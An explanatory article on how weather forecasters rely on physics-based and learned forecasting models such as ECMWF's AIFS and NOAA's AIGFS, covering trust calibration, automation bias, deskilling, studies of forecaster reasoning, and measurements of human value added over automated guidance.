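# How weather forecasters rely on learned models: trust, over-reliance and the loss of forecasting skill

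## What do forecasters work with, and what is new about learned models?

Weather forecasters are the meteorologists who turn observations and computer output into the forecasts and warnings that the public, pilots and emergency managers use. The automated forecasts they receive as aids are called guidance, and the forecast a weather service issues after a human has decided on it is the official forecast. For some seventy years the main guidance has come from physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and use equations of motion and heat to calculate how it will change. Since 2025 large forecasting centres have also run learned models, which predict the weather from patterns in past data without solving those equations. Learned models are fast and need little computing power, and on several measures they are more accurate than physics-based models, but their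 predictions come without an explanation. This raises the practical questions of how far a forecaster should rely on such a model and how years of reliance affect the forecaster's own ability to diagnose the weather. Engineers and psychologists asked both questions about autopilots and control rooms long before meteorologists had to.

### One forecast shift

Hurricane forecasting is a useful example because it follows a fixed schedule. *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, a guide that the US National Hurricane Center updated in June 2026, describes a cycle that begins at 1200 UTC and ends three hours later, when the agency issues the official forecast. Forecasters use observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys to estimate where the storm's centre is and how strong its winds are. Meanwhile, computing centres combine observations from around the globe with an earlier short-range forecast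 to produce an analysis, which is the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere at that hour and the starting point for the models.

Some guidance arrives too late for the official forecast. The 1200 UTC run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American global model, is not ready until about 1600 UTC, an hour after the forecast has gone out. The forecaster therefore uses the 0600 UTC run, which a program adjusts so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's actual position and strength at 1200 UTC. The Center calls this adjusted version an interpolated model, and many of the aids on a forecaster's screen are of this kind.

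The forecaster then compares the aids with one another and with the latest observations, decides on a track and a set of wind speeds, and writes a discussion that describes the uncertainty. Afterwards the Center compares its forecasts with what the storms did, and it publishes the errors every year. According to its guide, official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model, a claim that now has to be checked against learned models. A local office that forecasts rain and temperature works different hours and uses different products, but it follows much the same steps.

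### The kinds of guidance

In numerical weather prediction, a physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates, in steps of minutes, how air, heat and moisture move through it. The GFS has a grid spacing of about 13 km. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose output is used by national services across Europe, runs a model with a spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. A shower can be smaller than one grid box, so modellers add schemes that estimate the combined effect of all the showers in a box from the average conditions there. These schemes are a common source of systematic error.

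Post-processing statistically corrects a model's raw output using its past errors. If a model has run two degrees too warm on clear, calm nights in a certain valley, the correction subtracts two degrees whenever the model predicts such a night. This works only while the model's errors stay the same. ECMWF recalibrates its rainfall post-processing with each new version of its physics-based model, which it considers especially important when the model's treatment of rain has changed. Forecasters also make their own mental corrections, which go out of date in the same way, but nobody issues recalibrations for them.

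An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, made to show the range of possible outcomes. A forecasting centre runs its model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small random changes to the model as well. When the forecasts stay close together, the forecaster has reason to be confident, provided that the spread is a reliable guide to the likely error. In a well-made ensemble, the typical spread equals the typical error of the ensemble's average. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the spread of the centre's learned ensemble is larger than the error for a range of variables, so a forecaster who relied on that spread would be less confident than the ensemble's record warrants.

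Consensus aids average the forecasts of several models. If one model puts the storm 60 km too far west and another puts it 40 km too far east, their average is only 10 km off. Averaging doesn't help when the models share the same error. Some aids are plain averages, while others weight the models or correct each for its past bias. The Hurricane Center's plain track consensus, TVCN, averages up to six aids. One of them is GDMI, the mean of a learned cyclone ensemble from Google DeepMind, adjusted to the current forecast cycle. GDMI is also included in the plain averages for wind speed and storm size. A forecaster who stays near the consensus therefore relies partly on a learned model, even if they never open one.

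Hurricane forecasters have for decades used regression equations, fitted to past data, that estimate a storm's future winds from its recent behaviour, the surrounding atmosphere and the ocean. A learned model extends this idea to the whole global atmosphere. It takes an analysis as input, predicts the weather some hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this out to ten or fifteen days. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to an archive of past weather. ECMWF first trained the current version of its learned ensemble on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. It then trained the model further on its own operational analyses from 2018 to 2024.

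Learned models therefore still depend on physics-based ones. The archive relies heavily on a physics-based model, and the learned ensemble starts each forecast from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based system. An error in that analysis can affect both learned and physics-based forecasts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The learned systems in service

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). That version, AIFS Single, produces one forecast at a time. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025, and its 51 forecasts run alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both learned versions to version 2 on 12 May 2026 and at the same time stopped running other developers' learned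 models in real time (ECMWF, 2026).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three systems in December 2025, as insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported. AIGFS makes a single forecast. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an emulator of the GFS, built by further training a Google DeepMind model. AIGEFS is an ensemble, and HGEFS pools it with NOAA's physics-based ensemble. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), AIGEFS has 31 members and needs 9% of the computing power of the physics-based ensemble. In early results it extended skill by 18 to 24 hours, so its forecast for day six is roughly as good as the older system's for day five. The 62-member hybrid outperformed both of the ensembles it combines in initial testing,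 which is some reason to think that the two kinds of model make some different mistakes.

### In what sense a learned model is opaque

Both kinds of model perform far too many calculations for a forecaster to rework a rain total by hand. But unlike a learned model's parameters, each term in a physics-based model represents a physical process, such as the release of heat by condensing vapour or the drag of the ground on the wind. A modeller can print out the terms and see which of them produced the rain.

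For example, ECMWF's *Inland penetration of wintertime maritime showers* explains that the IFS let the rain from a shower fall at once, at the grid point where the shower formed, although real showers can last an hour or more and blow well inland. In winter, the model therefore gave places inland of windward coasts too little rain, by several millimetres and occasionally by 10 mm or more. Because the cause was known, forecasters could tell when the error would appear. They could add rain inland on days with cold onshore wind and leave the forecast alone on other days. ECMWF changed the model's shower scheme in May 2026.

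Early versions of AIFS Single produced rain day after day under clear skies at certain grid points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia. The rain was usually 1 or 2 mm but sometimes as much as 25 mm, and not every run had the problem. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the fault to a link between soil moisture and rain that has no physical basis, which the model learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. There was no faulty line of code to correct, so the developers cut the weight by a factor of 100 and trained a new model, which had equivalent, though not identical, skill.

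The developers did find the cause, so "black box" would overstate the matter. They can also say why AIFS Single produces overly smooth weather maps. Its training penalised the square of each error, so a sharp front in the wrong place was penalised much more heavily than a blurred one. Both explanations concern a property of the training. The developers still cannot explain an individual forecast, such as why a particular low deepens over one stretch of sea in one run. A forecaster who disagrees with the model at that point has no chain of physical causes to inspect. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noted that operators who disagree with a computer need to trace back through its decisions to see how far they agree, and can do so only if the computer uses methods they can follow.

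Physical implausibility is a poor substitute for such a trace. AIFS Single has no hard constraints that tie one variable to another, and it has sometimes produced rain without cloud, which a forecaster can safely reject. But its temperatures near the ground can also be inconsistent with the air above them. ECMWF reports that in those situations they are often much more accurate than the IFS temperatures, so rejecting them for being inconsistent would often make the forecast worse.

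### Measuring skill

Whether a forecast is good depends on how hard the weather was to predict. Meteorologists therefore compare its error with that of a simple baseline. For hurricane tracks the baseline is a regression on the storm's position, recent motion and initial strength and on the date, with no information about the surrounding weather. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast's error is smaller:

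skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 km and the official forecast by 80 km, the skill is 100 × (200 − 80) / 200, or 60%. A forecast as accurate as the baseline scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

A forecast can have high skill even if the human contributed nothing. Value added measures the human's contribution by using the guidance as the baseline in the skill calculation. If the guidance in the same case had missed by 100 km, its skill would have been 50%, and the forecaster's value added would have been 100 × (100 − 80) / 100, or 20%.

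### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, time and self-confidence as well as trust. The hurricane forecaster may trust the 1200 UTC run of the GFS completely but be unable to rely on it because it arrives too late. A tired forecaster with ten minutes left may rely on a model he does not much trust.

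People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse", in which people stop monitoring properly or their decisions become biased. They call neglect of useful automation "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in while a faulty navigation system took it off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. The form of over-reliance that matters most at a forecast desk is automation bias, which means following an aid's wrong advice, or missing something the aid did not flag, because one has stopped checking.

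Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and the automation's real capability. Archives of old forecasts show what forecasters did but seldom how they felt, so in forecasting the workable definition of trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an aid and how reliable the aid is in that situation. The situation matters because an aid can be more reliable for one part of a forecast than another. AIFS, for example, underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones, so a forecaster can have good reason to rely on it for a storm's track but doubt its wind speeds.

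The opacity of learned models makes it harder for forecasters to calibrate their trust in them. Lee and See write that trust in automation can rest on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. With a learned model, the forecaster knows the purpose and can study the performance, but has little access to the process. They add that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A forecaster who knows only a model's average score has little basis for deciding whether one bad week was bad luck.

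Over-reliance can be measured by how often a forecaster follows wrong guidance, and under-reliance by how often they depart from right guidance. In an invented example, the guidance is right in 90 of 100 shifts. The forecaster follows it in 88 of those 90 shifts and in 7 of the 10 when it is wrong, so over-reliance is 7 in 10 and under-reliance is 2 in 90. If all three departures from wrong guidance succeed and both departures from right guidance fail, 91 forecasts are right (88 + 3), compared with 90 if the forecaster had always followed the guidance. If only one of the three succeeds, the total is 89, which is worse than always following it.

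The forecaster follows most of the wrong guidance, even though the overall rates suggest decent calibration, with the guidance followed 95% of the time and right 90% of the time. The forecaster is still choosing with some care, since three of the five departures are from wrong guidance, compared with one in ten if departures were random.

If the guidance improves until it is right 96 times in 100 and the forecaster's habits stay the same, the forecaster corrects about one of the four wrong cases and spoils about two of the 96 right ones. The total is then about 95, one fewer than the guidance would get alone. With these rates, the break-even point is guidance that is right about 93% of the time. Above that, the forecaster lowers the score despite being no worse at the job than before. This count treats every shift as equal, though, and correcting one forecast on the day of a flood may outweigh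 spoiling many forecasts of drizzle.

Over a career, forecasters can also be deskilled, meaning that they lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that exercises it. Bainbridge argued that knowledge people seldom use becomes harder to recall, and that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She also pointed out that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day with skills from their earlier work, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills. Her argument was about process plants and drew on general findings on memory and practice, and she had no measurements of forecasters.

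## How do expert forecasters reason?

A forecaster who can diagnose the weather knows why it is going to rain as well as whether it will. Much of the knowledge behind this ability is never written down. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the storeys she could see. If she still could not see the tenth floor at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable to her, but no official procedure would have allowed it. Psychologists uncover such knowledge with cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out how skilled people think at work.

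### Getting at what forecasters think

In an interview about a past incident, the forecaster describes a recent forecast, and the researcher turns the account into a timeline and goes back through it step by step. Hoffman's script has the researcher ask what information the forecaster needed at each point, whether they formed a picture of the situation, when they looked at guidance and how they knew whether to trust it. Questions about one case work better than questions about how the forecaster usually thinks. Such interviews bring out cues and reasons that the forecast itself doesn't show. But the forecaster already knows how the weather turned out, and may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was.

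Having forecasters think aloud while they work on a case reduces the problem of hindsight. Researchers then sort the transcript into categories such as goals, observations and hypotheses. An experienced typist needs seven to ten hours to transcribe each hour of tape, and the sorting takes even longer, which helps to explain why the samples are so small. A forecaster who recognises a pattern at a glance may also be unable to say how they did it.

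Watching forecasters on shift shows which displays they open, in what order and with how many interruptions. Russell and Kreahling, in *Understanding the Forecasting Process and Implications for Computing Tool Design*, argue that designers of forecasting software need to understand the whole forecasting process, but they found no comprehensive task analysis of it in the literature. Observation alone would not be enough to produce one, because an observer cannot tell, for example, whether a forecaster is studying a satellite image to form a first impression or to test a hypothesis. Hoffman's team thought it best to observe during changing weather, on a forecaster's first shift after several days off, because anyone who had worked the day before would arrive with a picture of the weather already in mind.

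In concept mapping, a researcher records what forecasters know by breaking their statements into short propositions and linking them in a diagram. Hoffman used one forecaster's account of summer on the Gulf Coast to derive the propositions that high pressure dominates the region and that it keeps fronts to the north. Such a map can hold a lot of local knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge the forecaster uses when a deadline is an hour away.

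Hoffman also describes a way to check these methods against each other. The researcher first shows the forecaster two simple flow diagrams of forecasting, both deliberately wrong, and asks which is closer to the truth and how to correct it. Weeks or months later, the forecaster tries to pick out their own corrected diagram from among their colleagues'. Finally, the researcher watches the forecaster work a real shift to see whether they follow their corrected diagram.

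### From the large scale to the local

In the textbook method, which meteorologists call the forecast funnel, the forecaster begins with the weather pattern over a continent or hemisphere, then examines the region's fronts and pressure systems, and finally considers the coast, valley or airfield that the forecast is for. This order has a physical basis, since large systems last longer than small ones and strongly influence which small ones can develop.

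Forecasters build a mental model, a picture of the atmosphere that links causes to effects and that they can run forward in time. On a training site run by EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency, a trainer offered a scale for these mental models, which the trainer called "goofy". Forecasters at level 1 see one flat map at one moment. Those at level 5 move back and forth through time and space, and readily find discrepancies in physics-based models. Those at level 3 understand the atmosphere in three dimensions but rely heavily on a physics-based model both to create their picture and to verify it, so the check is circular.

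Penn State's *A Wise Forecasting Philosophy* uses a rainstorm at Atlantic City, New Jersey, as a teaching case. The models predicted huge rain totals. A forecaster working down from the large scale would first ask whether the weather pattern could supply enough moisture for them. In storms of this type, the moisture often arrives on a low-level jet, a band of strong wind about 1.5 km up. On the day before the storm, a GFS forecast suggested that the strongest part of the jet would be offshore. The forecaster would therefore expect much of the moisture to miss the city and suspect that the predicted totals were too high.

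The forecaster then asks why the picture and the guidance differ. The model may have started from a faulty analysis, which the forecaster can check against satellite images. It may handle some process badly, in which case the same error has probably appeared before in similar weather. Or the forecaster may have missed something the model got right. Depending on the answer, the forecaster revises the rain total or the picture, then repeats the comparison as new observations come in. Atlantic City received 1.24 inches (about 31 mm), a record for the date but far less than the models had predicted. Students who had followed the models made huge errors.

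The case is tidier than a real shift, because the teacher chose it knowing the outcome. It also shows how hard it is to form a picture before looking at any guidance, as the strictest version of the method requires. The forecaster doubted the predicted rain because of the GFS wind forecast, which is itself guidance. In Hoffman's diagram of expert forecasting, model output is among the data from the start, alongside satellite images and radar. The important part of the diagram is a loop in which the forecaster's picture raises questions, the forecaster looks for more data to answer them, and the data change the picture. Forecasters also start with ideas from the previous shift. In *Masters of Uncertainty*, the sociologist Daipha describes a shift change in which the departing forecaster goes through the relevant displays with the incoming one and makes a case for the decisions behind the current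 forecast.

Much of this reasoning is visual. Participants in *Spatial Thinking in Meteorology* worked with nine charts and images from a weather event in autumn 2015 and reported which of six kinds of spatial thinking they had used. Mental animation and "disembedding", which means picking a pattern out of a cluttered background, stood out. *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?* (Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, 2009) compared what experts in physics and meteorology did when something in their data did not fit. The physicists mentally simulated the process, while the meteorologists mentally altered the image, as one might slide a misplaced front along a map. This fits somewhat poorly with the idea that forecasters mentally simulate the atmosphere. Perhaps they do so while building the picture and use quicker methods once they notice a discrepancy.

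A forecaster can instead open the guidance first and adjust it. At Atlantic City, a forecaster working this way might have felt the totals looked high and cut them by a quarter, with no particular reason to choose a quarter over a half. This is much faster, and it starts from a good number if the guidance is usually right. But a forecaster who looks only for reasons to change the model's number may not check for a storm the model missed.

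### How many forecasters work this way

*Turning pictures into numbers* (Trafton, Kirschenbaum and colleagues, 2000) analysed how expert forecasters use complex weather charts. Jones and Joslyn drew on that work in *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, looking for a stage at which forecasters build a complex mental model of current conditions. They recorded four US Navy forecasters on Whidbey Island, Washington, who thought aloud while writing an airfield forecast and dealing with phone calls and visitors. The researchers could detect such a stage in few of the four. Most of the forecasters applied rules of thumb, such as expecting strong southerly winds on the island when a weather system approaches the coast. All of them gave some thought to how uncertain the weather models were, but they rarely checked how well the models had done in recent days.

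In a second study, Navy forecasters filled in a questionnaire after each airfield forecast, rating the models and listing the checks they had made. They used much the same sources and checks even when they judged the models to be doing badly, which Jones and Joslyn had not expected. The researchers suspect that the limits of working memory are the reason. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and fewer when they are hurried or interrupted, so they fall back on routines they know well. The study included only four people at one base, too few to show how forecasters in general behave. Still, a forecaster who makes the same checks when the models are doing badly will find it hard to judge how much to trust them.

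*Minding the Weather* (Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, 2017) is a book on research into forecasting expertise. McCarthy, a retired Canadian forecaster, writes in a review of the same title that the book argues that relying on models and rules of thumb stunts a forecaster's professional growth. The woman who counted storeys in the fog also used a rule of thumb, so the harm presumably comes from applying a rule without knowing when it fails.

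In Hoffman's description, beginners rely too much on model guidance, and forecasters of medium skill try to decide whether a model's forecast as a whole is right or wrong. Experts know each product's biases and avoid judging a forecast as a whole, so they can accept a model's storm track while doubting its rainfall. In terms of trust calibration, only the experts vary their reliance with the situation. Hoffman offers these profiles as suggestions to other researchers, not as measurements.

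The psychologists Pliske, Crandall and Klein did count something. They coded forecasters' accounts of their own forecasts for five kinds of mental activity and compared three levels of skill. LaDue, Heinselman and Hoffman (2013), in *Proficiency Scaling of Warning Forecasters*, reproduce the frequencies:

| Activity in the forecaster's account | High skill | Medium skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
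| Noticing patterns | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Seeking information | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Organising and explaining information | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Using a visual mental picture | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reflecting on their own thinking | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Forecasters of medium skill noticed almost as many patterns as the best ones and mentioned mental pictures just as often, but the best did far more to explain what they had seen. The least skilled sought slightly more information than the middle group but drew much less from it. These findings come from counts of what forecasters said, and experienced forecasters may be better at describing their job. The counts also can't show that explaining the weather makes a forecast more accurate.

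Pliske and her colleagues also sorted forecasters into types. "Scientists" question their own assumptions and spend much of their time on their mental model of the weather. "Proceduralists" are competent but apply a fixed set of strategies, while "mechanics" follow standard procedures with only a superficial understanding of the weather. The "disengaged" spend almost no time on a mental model and far more on the guidance. Only two of the military forecasters in the research, both with considerable experience, had reached the highest level. Experience alone is not enough, since some mechanics have years of it. Hoffman notes that scientists are likely to act like mechanics when under stress or when the problem is easy. If better guidance makes more days look easy, even the best forecasters may spend more time working like mechanics.

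Forecasters who issue tornado warnings have only minutes to decide and less help from global models. *The Role of Expert Warning Forecasters* (Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues, 2003) lists radar data and reports from storm spotters among the things these forecasters weigh. To study this kind of reasoning, LaDue and colleagues had 12 forecasters from the US National Weather Service each work through four storm cases using data from an experimental radar. Each forecaster then watched a video of their own screen and recalled what they had been thinking.

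In the early results, explaining what radar signatures meant was a weaker sign of skill than it had been in Pliske's work, where it had best separated the skill levels. Even young forecasters gave these explanations, because their training course had taught them to. Reflection on their own thinking seemed a better sign of expertise, though the researchers called this impression subjective. They had also struggled to recruit clear novices. Only three of the 12 forecasters had taken the course within the past year, and one supposed beginner had chased storms extensively. Still, the result suggests that forecasters can learn to give the right explanation before they acquire the judgement it is supposed to show.

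### When the guidance is a learned model

*Minding the weather* came out eight years before ECMWF put its first learned model into service, and most of the studies above are older still. Their findings about human limits should still apply. The Navy forecasters tended to avoid direct comparisons between models, and a forecaster who now uses learned models as well as physics-based ones has more models to compare and the same working memory. How experts reason about the atmosphere remains poorly understood, and according to the description of the project *Cognition in the Wild*, there is no theoretical basis yet for understanding it. The project's researchers join 11-day field studies of storms, where they can watch and question both experienced scientists and students.

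Some of the steps change little when forecasters switch models. Forecasters can build a picture of the weather from satellite images, radar and surface reports whatever guidance they use. They can also check the starting analysis, which is the same for ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles. This check took up the largest share of the Navy forecasters' time. They can still compare the positions of highs, lows and fronts, although the overly smooth maps of AIFS Single probably make a sharp front harder to pick out.

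Learned models most hinder forecasters in working out why the guidance differs from their own picture of the weather. With a physics-based model, a forecaster can look at intermediate quantities, such as the moisture carried by the wind and the speed of the rising air, and find where the model's forecast diverges from their own. A learned model may supply few of these quantities, and those it does supply are separate outputs of the same calculation, so one need not cause another.

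The Atlantic City argument is weaker when the forecast comes from a learned model. Suppose such a model put the low-level jet offshore and heavy rain over the city. The forecaster could still reason that, if the wind forecast is right, less rain will fall than the model predicts, because the real atmosphere obeys physics whether or not the model does. But they could not conclude that the rain forecast is the faulty one. The model may have learned from past storms that rain reaches the city in such patterns, and the error may lie in the wind forecast. As with the AIFS temperatures, which are often more accurate despite being inconsistent with the air above them, the inconsistency shows that something is wrong but not which part of the forecast to distrust.

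Forecasters can learn to correct for some of a model's biases, as experts already do with physics-based models, even when nobody can explain them. If forecasters know why a bias occurs, they can predict when to expect it, as with the winter showers that the IFS failed to carry inland. Otherwise they need enough past cases to work out when it appears, and they have to start collecting cases again when the developers retrain the model.

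## How much do forecasters improve on automated guidance?

Forecasters who diagnose the weather well ought to issue better forecasts than the guidance they started from. Weather services have checked for decades whether they do, by comparing both with what happened. The measure is value added, which is the skill formula with the guidance as its baseline:

value added = 100 × (guidance error − human error) / guidance error

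The measure covers accuracy alone, so it gives no credit for helping a mayor decide whether to close the schools.

### Why value added is hard to measure

A forecaster's edits can improve the edited forecasts much more than they improve the full set. Suppose guidance for the daily high temperature misses by 3.0 degrees on average. The forecaster edits 20% of the forecasts and cuts their average error from 6.0 to 4.5 degrees, a gain of 25% that reflects the forecaster's judgement when they choose to act. The forecaster leaves the other 80% unchanged, and these miss by 2.25 degrees on average. The average error across all the forecasts the public receives therefore falls to 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2.7 degrees, a gain of 10%.

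Suppose that a simple bias correction would also have cut the error on those difficult days to 4.5 degrees. The forecaster's value added over the corrected guidance is then zero, even though the forecaster did the same work. Much of the disagreement about human forecasters comes from this choice of baseline.

Forecasters also have an advantage in most comparisons, because they have seen the guidance and usually have newer information. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) compared official US forecasts with guidance that forecasters had received seven or eight hours before issuing them. Some of the forecasters' improvement in such a comparison comes from later observations and model runs, which an automated system could also use.

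An average improvement close to zero is also ambiguous, because the forecaster may have changed nothing or may have made good and bad edits that cancelled out. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, scored 590 human and automated forecasts of the high temperature in Oklahoma City. They argued for studying the whole pattern of forecasts and observations, because summary scores leave much of it out. For example, a forecaster who is excellent in cold snaps and careless in mild weather can have the same average error as one who is mediocre all year.

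### Temperature

Most older comparisons use model output statistics (MOS) as the baseline. MOS post-processes a model's output into forecasts for particular weather stations, using equations fitted to past cases. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared MOS with official forecasts at 30 US stations from July to early November 2003. They chose cities with a local forecast office, where forecasters should know the weather well. They also averaged the MOS forecasts from four models into a consensus forecast.

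The forecasters' value added for temperature was about 8% against the best single MOS and about −3% against the consensus. The errors below are in degrees Fahrenheit, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Forecast | Official error | Consensus error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day's high | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.9% |
| First night's low | 2.26 | 2.10 | −7.6% |
| Second day's high | 2.51 | 2.52 | 0.4% |
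| Second night's low | 2.60 | 2.43 | −7.0% |

Forecasters were about as accurate as the consensus, a simple average of four forecasts, on daytime highs and less accurate on overnight lows. Their biases rose and fell with those of the consensus through the season but were slightly smaller, so they evidently relied on MOS and knew something about its faults.

A longer study, *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005), covered 29 places from August 2003 to August 2004. The consensus matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly all of them. An average that weighted each MOS by its past performance did even better. Forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day, when fresh observations help most.

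Averaging also improves forecasts made by people. In a beginners' course at the University of Washington, students predicted temperature and the chance of rain at Seattle-Tacoma airport. Mass (2019) reports in *The Genius of Crowd Weather Forecasting* that the class average beat the local National Weather Service office by a considerable margin. The result shows that an average can be hard to beat, but it is weak evidence about the value of training, because it covers one term at one airport and compares the average of a whole class with a single official forecast.

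Ruth and colleagues looked at many more stations, about 1,200, and found large regional differences. Forecasters at some offices in the central plains improved on MOS forecasts of high temperatures for the first three days by up to 26%, but temperature forecasts from some offices in the mountainous West were up to 31% worse than MOS. The western result is partly an artefact, because the official forecast describes a square 5 km across while MOS is fitted to the exact site of the thermometer. On a steep slope, the two can have quite different temperatures.

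The same article describes a fairer test in the West, which compared the official forecasts for days four to seven with a version of MOS on the same 5 km grid. Forecasters had not seen this version. Its errors were smaller than theirs at 217 stations with ordinary MOS forecasts and at 121 remote sites without them, where local knowledge should have helped forecasters most.

Forecasters improved on the guidance when a model developed a fault. In the summer of 2007, a known problem with how the GFS handled heat from the ground produced unusually poor MOS forecasts of the first night's low. The official forecasts Ruth and colleagues examined did not appear to be affected. Such a fault has little effect on a score averaged over years, because the developers eventually repair it.

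The Weather Prediction Center, the NOAA office that issues national rain forecasts and temperature forecasts for days three to seven, provides the comparison that most clearly separates raw from corrected guidance. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) found that the Center's forecasters improved on MOS forecasts of high temperatures by 4 to 5%, even when they issued their forecast four hours before that MOS run was ready. In 2012 their forecasts were also significantly better than the raw output of every global model tested, after the Center had adjusted that output to a finer grid.

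Bias correction changed the result, making the average of ECMWF's ensemble significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. The forecasters had chosen weights for bias-corrected models and then edited the result, so at that range their choices made the forecast less accurate than one piece of the available guidance. The correction routine keeps a running estimate of each model's bias at each grid point and subtracts it from the next forecast. Each day, the new estimate is 98% of the old one plus 2% of the latest error. If the old estimate is 2.0 degrees and the latest forecast was 4.0 degrees too warm, the new estimate is 2.04 degrees.

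### Rain

In 2003, official forecasts of whether it would rain were slightly less accurate than the consensus. Meteorologists grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower scores are better. In the study by Baars and colleagues, the official forecasts scored 0.094 and the consensus 0.090, and the consensus scored better in all four 12-hour periods they tested.

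Forecasting the amount of rain is harder, and the Weather Prediction Center's record there is stronger. When Novak and his colleagues studied it, forecasters still drew the contours of expected rainfall by hand. The Center scores them on areas with at least one inch (25.4 mm) in 24 hours, using the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect threat score is 1. For the first day ahead, the forecasters' score was 20 to 40% higher than those of the GFS and NOAA's regional model over about two decades, and 5 to 15% higher than that of ECMWF's main model from 2008 to 2012. The GFS's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but the forecasters' score rose too. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier calculation, for 2001, gave 14 years, so the forecasters' lead had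 hardly shrunk in a decade.

The models predicted too little heavy rain, so forecasters could have gained some of their lead just by raising the amounts. Novak and colleagues therefore rescaled each forecast to match the observed mix of light and heavy amounts, and scored only the placement of the rain. Forecasters were still significantly better than the GFS and ECMWF models in 2011 and 2012, which shows that they were placing the rain better as well as correcting the amounts.

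Their lead disappeared against an automated product that combined several models. Where the models agreed, this product kept the detail of the sharper ones, and where they disagreed it moved towards a smoother average. It then corrected the amounts for bias and added the effect of mountains. It was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. The results for rain were:

| Rain forecast | Against single models | Against the corrected multi-model product |
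|---|---|---|
| 1 inch, day 1 | Forecasters better | No significant difference in 2012 |
| 1 inch, day 3 | Forecasters better | No significant difference in 2012 |
| 3 inches, day 1 | Forecasters better than ECMWF in 2011 and 2012, and than the GFS in 2012 | Similar skill |
| 3 inches, day 3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

At one inch, forecasters' improvement over automated guidance varied little with lead time. At three inches (76 mm), they beat the individual models on the first day but had lost that advantage by the third. They could use observations of moisture and rising air for the first 6 to 12 hours, but relied almost entirely on blends of models beyond 36 hours.

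The corrected product also relied on human judgement, since meteorologists adjusted its settings about every six weeks in response to recent errors. A draw with it therefore means that forecasters who changed individual forecasts did no better than colleagues who adjusted the product's settings.

### Which edits pay off

A small Canadian trial compared one good forecaster with a very simple forecasting method. In 2001 the Prairie and Arctic Storm Prediction Centre in Winnipeg began issuing forecasts for days three to five directly from SCRIBE, a computer system, mainly because of workload. Meteorologists complained that they could do better. The office offered to score any changes they proposed, but nobody took up the offer for more than three years.

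Carlsen, who had the office's best verification scores in 2004, finally agreed to take part. From 30 September to 15 December that year, he revised SCRIBE's forecasts for five Prairie cities after comparing several models and outside forecasts. His colleague Purcell compared his results with those of an office routine that made a few fixed changes without using any meteorology. For example, it never allowed a forecast sunnier than a mix of sun and cloud, and it raised the daytime high whenever the high and low were less than nine degrees apart. Purcell and Carlsen report that Carlsen reduced SCRIBE's error by 4%, while the routine reduced it by 9%.

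Carlsen and the routine both cut SCRIBE's error on cloud, where it had an obvious bias, by more than half. On temperature, Carlsen reduced the error by 6% and the routine by 18%. He made good changes to daytime highs but poor ones to overnight lows, and he stopped editing the lows after a run of large misses. He did worst on rain, where only 27 of his 75 changes improved the forecast and the error rose by about 7%. In a survey, the public cared most about rain and least about cloud.

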